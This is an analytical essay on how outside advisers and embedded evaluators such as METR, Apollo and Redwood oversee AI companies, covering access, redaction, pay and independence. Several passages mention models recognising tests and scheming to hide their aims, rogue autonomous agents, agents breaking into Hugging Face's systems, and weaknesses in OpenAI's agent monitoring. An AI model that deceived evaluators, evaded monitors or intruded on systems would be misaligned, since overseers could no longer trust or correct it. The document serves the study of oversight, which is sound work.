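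This record is much better evidence of influence than anything available for OpenAI's council, because the advice, the company's reply and the follow-up are all public. DeepMind might have made some of the changes anyway, but it is easy to trace a new button to a specific complaint about a button. But most of these fixes were fairly easy to make, and none of them limited what DeepMind or its parent company could do later.

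#### What the reviewers missed or could not settle

The largest controversy came to light without the panel, when *New Scientist* reported on the data agreement in April 2016. The reviewers can hardly be blamed for that, since the panel was only two months old and the data had been transferred before it existed. Their treatment of the controversy in 2017 is more open to criticism. They had insisted that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google, yet they declined to comment further on DeepMind's data-protection duties once their lawyer had concluded that the hospital was legally responsible.

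The campaign group medConfidential attacked another part of the report, the reviewers' call for a new mechanism that would let companies test products without compromising patients' confidentiality. It said that ways of doing this already existed and that DeepMind had not used them. DeepMind had by then developed simulated hospital data for testing, which the panel praised. DeepMind judged its own early work more harshly than the panel did. In a statement that the panel reprinted in 2018, the company admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and "got that wrong".

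The reviewers also lacked a firm grasp of the product, although they were allowed to look at almost everything. Quartz reported that Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist on the panel, told journalists in 2017 that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. DeepMind then said that Streams used no AI and that she might have misspoken. At the same briefing, Huppert gave his interpretation of how the company's plans for health-service data had changed. When Quartz asked about this, Burbidge said the panel had never discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had evolved. The panel had no specialist in data protection, the subject of the main dispute.

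In their second year, the reviewers asked how DeepMind Health would make money and found that the company hadn't decided whether to profit from British hospitals, earn money abroad, or promote Google's other services. They saw no sign that it planned to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and its contracts restricted how it could use the data. They also asked what would happen to the company's promises if Alphabet, which owned both Google and DeepMind, gave it different instructions or a new chief executive took over. DeepMind promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers accepted that the cloud was secure but asked the company to explain in plain language what the promise meant.

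Some of the missing information lay outside DeepMind. The panel had no role in reviewing the Royal Free, and in 2018 it finished its report without seeing the results of a law firm's audit of how the hospital used Streams. It was also waiting for formal evaluations of the three projects it had examined the year before, so it could not say whether any of them helped patients. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, claimed that the reviewers had "full access to our work". That may have been true of the division, but the access didn't extend to the hospital or Alphabet.

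The lack of a confidentiality agreement also limited what the panel could learn. Huppert wrote that members had a right to hear about matters inside DeepMind Health, but that some matters at Alphabet couldn't be shared with them and others required a non-disclosure agreement. The freedom to publish had made the reviewers more credible, but it kept them from some information about Alphabet, where someone could overrule DeepMind's promises. It would probably have been better to let members publish what they learned about DeepMind Health and have them sign a narrow agreement that covered Alphabet's plans but still let them say publicly whether those plans worried them.

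#### How the panel ended

*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. It was published on 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's question about Alphabet. It promised that hospitals would keep strict control of patient data, and did not mention the reviewers. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind explained that the panel focused too much on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

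That might have been a reason to add members from other countries. Huppert wrote that the research work went back to DeepMind and the applied work went to Google Health, and that neither set up an equivalent panel. The change came just when the reviewers could have tested whether the old promises survived under a new owner. DeepMind did not confirm until September 2019 that DeepMind Health had joined Google Health, so there was plenty of time for such a review. Huppert called the panel's results a "mixed bag", with real improvements at DeepMind Health but no lasting demonstration that the public could trust it. If the panel's mandate had bound whoever took over the product, at least for a fixed period, the reviewers could have reported on the move.

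### What useful access needs besides permission

DeepMind's reviewers could ask for nearly anything, but limited reading time restricted what they could use. They wrote in 2017 that they couldn't scrutinise every aspect of the company's work, and that unpaid service was unsustainable for members whose employers wouldn't donate their time. By 2018 the terms required them to attend at least three of the four meetings each year. A company that wants its advisers to examine incident reports has to allow for days of reading between meetings, and should send the papers early enough for advisers to read them.

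Technical staff matter at least as much. First Base found weaknesses in two weeks that the nine reviewers could not have found themselves, and a specialist at the press briefing could have corrected the mistake about Streams. But the panel hired its experts for single projects, and in 2018 it decided against another security audit. An advisory board at a company that releases new models every few months would need someone to follow the evaluations throughout the year. That person would probably cost more than the panel's entire £59,315.

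Part-time advisers also need a named contact inside the company, with enough authority to get documents from other departments and a deadline for answering. Outsiders often don't know what to request, and a contact can solve this by giving them a list of existing evaluations, incident files and risk assessments. Such a contact could have pointed DeepMind's reviewers to the early plans for the Royal Free project. The contact shouldn't be the advisers' only source of information, because someone who controls every request can delay the awkward ones. Advisers should be able to speak to staff directly, without a manager present.

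Finally, advisers need the right to record what the company refused to show them. The record should give the date of each request, who decided it and why, and any late or partial answers. Incomplete answers are a problem even for stronger bodies, as Meta's Oversight Board found. Neither of the DeepMind panel's annual reports lists its requests and the replies, so readers can't tell whether the company ever refused one. If the second report had included the fact that the reviewers could not see Alphabet's plans for the division, readers would have known in June 2018 which promises the panel could not check.

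## What evaluators working inside the companies may see and publish

Full-time evaluators have had much more access to AI companies than DeepMind's part-time reviewers did. The leading example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. By mid-October 2026, six of its staff had company hardware and office space at Anthropic. METR's work is the best available evidence of how much an AI company can show outsiders and how much of that it can keep them from publishing.

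### Why evaluators want more than the finished model

The simplest way to evaluate a model is to give it tasks and record what it does. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests are losing value because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A model that could deceive people and recognise a test might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model could recognise those too. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

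Apollo Research also wants outsiders to review training runs, the process that produces a model. Scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, could start during training and leave few signs in the finished model. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could learn. But detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and evaluators who worked with several developers could build up those skills in one place. The evaluators would see sensitive material but publish only their conclusion, to protect the developer's secrets.

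Another problem with testing a model just before its release is that companies use new models internally first, and a January 2025 essay in METR's *Updates* argues that a model can already be dangerous at that stage. Only someone inside the company, or at least in regular contact with it, can assess a model that customers have never seen.

### METR's access before October 2026

In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. DeepMind's reviewers had worked from similar material.

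OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators, who needed written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included unreleased models, all their outputs, the evaluators' own work with them, and even the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but nothing in the excerpts prevented it from refusing approval on other grounds.

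OpenAI was fairly generous in other ways. Before releasing GPT-5, it gave outside testers early versions of the model, including some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When outside experts recommended changes to OpenAI's risk tests for another model, gpt-oss, the company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A duty to respond would require this, and OpenAI did it voluntarily for technical evaluators in 2025. There is no sign that it did the same when its well-being council objected to adult mode a few months later.

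METR's next large project was a pilot assessment of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) run autonomously without human knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used these models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

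According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary and so a weak source, any company could have withdrawn without explanation before the report was published, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. This probably made it easier to recruit companies. But if the summary is right, a company with alarming results could have withdrawn without readers knowing.

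METR was also reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. After Anthropic prepared changes to its report, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, which they usually cannot when evaluators and companies settle disagreements in draft.

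#### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. Reuters reported that the investigators had planned to spend two days there but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts they had received, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit.

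If the investigators had kept to the original two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records. They noticed the gaps because they knew what a full set of transcripts should look like, and they could return because OpenAI agreed to it. A panel of visiting advisers would probably have missed the gaps. OpenAI may not have meant to hide anything, since the records of a large incident are hard to assemble, but the investigators would have had the same problem either way.

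OpenAI redacted non-public information from the two organisations' report, which came out on 26 August. The organisations also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

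That unusually candid admission shows that an evaluator with full control over its text may still soften a criticism to be invited back, a pressure that is not written into any contract. Readers will also find a softened criticism harder to detect than a blacked-out paragraph.

#### A pilot inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and that the devices it issued to them never left the premises.

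The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they expected more openness in future projects. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

### The dispute over editorial control

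In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies who could publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning the company could not approve, change or block what they wrote. Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that included independent evaluation without details of how it should work.

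Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month: independent control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The three demands depend on one another, because a company that cannot change a report may still be able to punish the evaluators by ending their access.

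In October, Reuters reported on private negotiations that looked quite different from the public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Proposals included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

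Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It said it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until they knew its models and had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This gives OpenAI considerably less control than the approval clause in its 2025 contracts, though evaluators in the summer pilot had not been free to disclose redactions.

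Both accounts can be partly true, because a company can give up its right to approve a report and still remove the evidence from it. A person with experience of the companies told Reuters that the information the companies regard as their most valuable property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Training methods, for example, help determine what a model can do, and competitors would like to know them.

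Confining an evaluator to one company would also do harm. Apollo's argument for outside reviewers depends on them building expertise across several developers, and METR could not have compared four companies under a strict rule. A company could reduce the risk in other ways, such as by putting different staff on each assignment and having them work only on its own devices.

### Anthropic's three tiers

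Anthropic announced its new arrangements on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives security and commercial secrecy as the company's reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

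UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the top level, where access is close to an employee's.

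According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR's six staff can use internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. These conversations could matter as much as access to documents, because someone who works in the building, unlike DeepMind's reviewers, can hear about a problem before anyone has written a report on it.

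METR probably can't open files that Anthropic's own risk assessors can't open, so its access depends on how much the company shows its own risk staff. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, but the company can redact limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture (the internal design of a model). METR can tell readers what kind of information was redacted and whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

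Being able to criticise a redaction publicly is an improvement, because the company has to consider how the criticism would look. This helps most when the evaluator can describe the missing material without revealing it. If the existence of a technique is secret, METR may only be able to say that something important is missing.

### METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published its most detailed study of a single company so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If it is, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than the company or anyone else has prepared for.

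The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR figures on model training, the computing power used in different areas, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. It did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

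METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and their view of what might slow progress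 changed several times as they got more detailed information.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Several news reports stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR's account confirms this but adds that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most ..." for reaching those conclusions, which does not mean that most of the text is missing. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

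METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. A reader who suspects that the true figure is closer to 1.3 than to 2 can examine the published index scores but cannot check the material that persuaded most of METR's team.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers that worry METR.

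The road-map argument is serious, because evidence that AI research is speeding up may well include instructions for speeding it up further. The commercial argument is a much weaker reason to keep the public uninformed, and Anthropic was about to sell shares for the first time. Outsiders cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose, but someone who had read both the redacted and full versions could.

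This assessment was separate from the new embedded arrangement, and Anthropic had wider redaction rights than it later claimed for METR's top-tier work. METR's terms have varied considerably from one project to another:

| Project | What METR could examine | What the company could redact | What METR could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models and facts about their use | Non-public information | Whether important information was missing |
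| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Transcripts of the agents' activity | Non-public information | That it had edited the report after OpenAI's comments, and in what respects |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Sensitive information in a broad summary | Nothing independently |
| Acceleration study at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Data on training, test scores and AI use, and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
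| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Systems broadly comparable to those of the company's risk assessors | Limited categories, such as customer data and certain architecture details | What kind of information was missing, and whether the redaction was justified |

If Anthropic keeps to the narrower categories, a future report on the same subject should contain much more of the evidence. Whether it does will depend mainly on how broadly the company interprets "certain model architecture details".

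#### Is a conclusion without evidence enough?

Apollo's proposal relies on outsiders who examine secret material and report only their conclusions. That can work well for a question with a clear answer, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it promised. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the loss of human control over AI is not yet such a question. Companies do not make standard claims that an outsider can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because it learned in training to pass such tests.

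Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because accounting rules define what it means, but METR has no equivalent rules. Its acceleration report supports Cotra's argument, because capable people who had seen the same confidential evidence disagreed about it. Publishing more would let other researchers find mistakes and develop better methods. Still, a redacted report by METR is much more valuable than no report, partly because METR can catch errors in a company's public account.

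METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's public August risk report with internal evidence, including a private version of the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it found that the public report, overall, understated the acceleration of R&D.

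*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the public and private wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was close to Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to 2.

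### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire and Transluce develop ways to study what happens inside AI models, so the group covers more kinds of expertise than METR alone. One rule requires evaluators to get an attestation from OpenAI before publishing what its staff told them in conversation.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for checking such material. An engineer may be mistaken or describing a plan the company has dropped, and an evaluator may misunderstand a remark made over lunch. Evaluators should want to correct these errors before publication. But if OpenAI can delay or refuse the attestation, the rule gives it more than a right to correct facts. Employees may also be less candid when they know the company will review what they said.

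Critics object that the rule falls short of what Altman supported in September, when he backed independent evaluators with employee-like access. They have a point about the conversations. A colleague can repeat what an engineer said in an internal risk assessment without asking for an attestation, and an evaluator with editorial independence would decide which remarks to publish. OpenAI said in its September statement that companies should be able to protect sensitive information while evaluators control their findings. The rule would come closer to that position if it set a deadline for the attestation and gave evaluators the right to report a refusal.

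### Accenture's ties and the comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's standard for evaluators includes independence, meaning that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The choice has drawn objections on grounds of independence. Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

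A firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude could lose business if its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because an evaluator whose reports nobody trusts is of no use. Accenture could separate the evaluators from the consultants who sell Claude services, and its size may let it provide more staff than a nonprofit can. However, Anthropic may have the right to approve Accenture's reports, as it does with other new evaluators. If so, readers would have to trust a report that was written by Anthropic's business partner and that Anthropic could have blocked.

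Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that big banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argues that six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Others quoted in the article were much more positive, and one called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

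Bank examiners also have legal powers, so a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings. METR, by contrast, has access only as long as Anthropic consents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access involves a trade-off.

Even legal powers did not make bank examiners independent in practice. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He interviewed its staff and found they had been too deferential to the banks. Examiners depended on the banks for information and wanted to stay on good terms with them, so they were slow to look for problems and to insist on solutions. The New York Fed's culture of seeking consensus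 also discouraged people from voicing worries their colleagues didn't share.

METR and Redwood described a similar pressure when they admitted that fear of discouraging companies had affected their Hugging Face report. METR has some protection that the examiners lacked. It takes no payment for this work, as METR's *Featured Research* states, and it can publish its findings, whereas bank supervisors must keep most of theirs confidential. It has also publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice in 2026. But people who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

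### What an advisory board could do with the full reports

An advisory board that meets quarterly could not repeat METR's work, but it could read the results. At three minutes a page, METR's 100-page report on Anthropic would take a member five hours, and the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring would take about three. A hundred incident reports would take far longer, and the advisers would have to interpret the incidents themselves.

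Advisers with both the full and published versions of a report could judge whether each redaction protected a dangerous detail, a commercial secret or the company's reputation. They could then say publicly whether the published version gave a fair picture, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's August risk report would have been a good case for this, because readers of the private version needed no technical training to see that "not yet by a factor of 2" left out an important doubt.

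Advisory boards could also follow up on problems after the evaluators had left. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring system. An advisory board with their full report could ask for a list of the vulnerabilities, the date of each repair and an independent test of the most serious ones. If the answers were incomplete, it could ask again at the next meeting.

For this to work, the evaluators should send their report to the advisers and management at the same time, because management could delay the report or add a reassuring summary before passing it on. The evaluators' contract would have to permit this, and the advisers would need an hour or two with the evaluators without company staff present. The advisers would also have to sign a confidentiality agreement that still allowed them to say they considered the public version misleading. The company could withhold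 privileged legal advice and exclude any adviser who worked for a competitor.

A company might respond by showing evaluators less, since every extra reader could leak the report. That risk is probably modest with a few advisers the company chose itself, especially if they read the report on its premises. The larger difficulty is matching reports to the advisers who can use them. OpenAI's well-being council would get little from a study of training efficiency, but it could make good use of an evaluator's full report on how often ChatGPT mistakes children for adults.

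## How appointment, pay and tenure affect independence

Advisers who read an evaluator's full report could tell the public whether a company had redacted too much of it. But the company normally chooses those advisers, and it may also pay them, decide how long they serve, and employ the people who prepare their papers. These arrangements can affect what advisers are willing to say, even if no executive pressures them. An adviser who wants a second term may realize that a hostile public statement could prevent her reappointment.

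| How a company can influence its advisers | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people who are likely to agree with it, or whose names will impress the public | A separate committee or open nominations for the first members, after which the advisory board picks its own | Months of delay, and a group that may keep picking people like itself |
| Paying fees that members do not want to lose | Fixed fees from a fund that the company fills years ahead and cannot take back | A large sum up front, and no financial leverage over members who do poor work |
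| Renewing members it likes and removing members it does not | Fixed terms with removal only for misconduct, or one long term without renewal | An inactive member may stay for years, or an experienced one may have to leave |
| Supplying their staff and their facts | A secretariat of their own, a right to documents and a budget for outside experts | Salaries, and more people who could leak |

A company can give up one kind of influence over its advisers and keep others, such as control over their pay. Axon paid its ethics advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so an adviser who attended two meetings in a year earned $15,000. Nine of them still resigned. DeepMind's reviewers were unpaid and found that hard to sustain. Higher pay buys more of a member's time but also gives her more to lose, so the amount probably matters less than whether the company can stop the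 payments.

Axon also did not control its advisers' staff. The Policing Project, their chair's organization, did research for them, ran their meetings and drafted their reports. When the advisers fell out with the company, they still had people who could write and publish their side.

### Google's council of 2019

Google failed at choosing members. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on difficult uses of AI such as facial recognition. Two of the appointments caused immediate protest. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed legal protections for transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, a sensitive subject at Google because employees had campaigned the year before against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon.

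More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for James's removal. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, said on Twitter within days that he would not serve. Google dissolved the council, which had never met, on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

Google had a fair argument for including a range of political views, since a council without conservatives would also have drawn complaints. Its bigger mistake was presenting a finished list, because employees and outsiders could object only after the names were public, when dropping anyone would have looked like giving in. The protest also raised a practical problem, since advisers learn a lot from talking to staff, who are unlikely to confide in a member they consider illegitimate.

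Open nominations would probably have brought out these objections earlier, but the process is slow. Facebook, now Meta, announced its plan for an oversight body in November 2018 and did not name the first members until May 2020.

The members also had no security of tenure. Google ended the council with one statement, so even members who had attracted no protest lost their seats. Rules about removing individual members for misconduct would not have protected them, because the company could abolish the council.

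### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on the independence of AI advisers. The best evidence on whether appointment and pay change what reviewers report comes from a two-year field experiment at factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

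Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify any that filed inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

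Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and the average price plants reported paying would not have covered a proper audit at most plants. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions took part. The researchers randomly put half of them into a treatment group, where they changed four things:

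1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. They sent an independent technical agency back to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
4. From the start of the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

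Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a sample of the other plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions in both groups.

#### What changed

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a barely compliant result would attract less attention. With the four changes, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of about 80 percent.

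Some auditors worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports across the two groups and still found the improvement, so it did not come from recruiting more honest people. The same auditor skewed his reports less in a plant's favor when the plant was not paying him.

Pollution also fell in the treatment group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant), according to an independent survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. That makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

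Plants in the treatment group got all four changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the back-checks or the pay. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI advisers

The most useful lesson for AI companies probably comes from Gujarat's old audit system. It already had certification, limits on workloads and compulsory rotation, yet nearly a third of audits contained a false pass. Companies and legislators tend to turn to these safeguards first because they don't change who pays the auditor.

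Several AI developers could pay into a common fund that appoints and pays the people who review each of them, so that no developer directly appoints or pays its own reviewers. Random assignment would need some adjustment, because few organisations can test an advanced AI model and they have different specialisms, whereas factories in Gujarat could draw on many commercial firms that took the same kinds of measurement. Reviewers would have to be drawn at random from within a specialism, such as biological risk. Random assignment would also suit a single evaluation better than a standing advisory board, whose members need years to learn how a company works.

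Back-checks are harder to copy, although an AI model is in one way easier to re-test than a factory chimney. A company can store the exact version that the first evaluator examined, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. A second team could repeat OpenAI's test of how often its age-prediction system misclassified minors as adults and see whether it also got 12 percent.

It is hard to pay reviewers for accuracy when their job is to interpret results. A pollution reading can be checked against a legal limit, but no such limit exists for the chance that a model will escape human control, and METR's own staff disagreed about how to read the evidence from Anthropic. If a company or a common fund paid reviewers according to how closely a second reviewer agreed with them, it would reward conventional opinions. Basing pay on who turned out to be right would not work for rare disasters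 either, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a small risk will usually look correct for years.

Numbers also matter. If an auditor falsifies *f* readings, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one false reading is checked is:

1 − 0.8^*f*

| False readings | Chance that a back-check covers at least one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

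Auditors in Gujarat took many readings, so one who cheated regularly was likely to face a check. If reports about an AI company were checked at the same rate, an evaluator who wrote two misleading ones a year would have a 64 percent chance that neither would be checked. With so few reports, someone would have to check nearly all of them.

A partial solution is to ask reviewers narrower questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to confidential material verify specific claims that developers make about safety and security. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A claim such as "we fixed this vulnerability on 3 August" is fairly easy to check. Advisers could then spend their time on questions that tests can't settle.

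The last difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory. The plants presumably cut their emissions because an accurate report could now get them closed. An advisory board that reports only to the company it advises can become more honest without giving the company a reason to change its behavior.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, is the most elaborate attempt by a technology company to limit its own influence over outsiders. In July 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) described its members as 20 experts from around the world.

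#### Appointment, removal and money

Meta pays into a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the Oversight Board's members and supports their work. Members may serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. This protection is important because members reportedly receive six-figure pay for part-time work.

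Julie Owono, one of the Oversight Board's first members, writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that Meta chose many of that first group and that the Board now does its own recruiting. She thinks it still has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. One might expect this kind of imbalance when a group picks its own successors.

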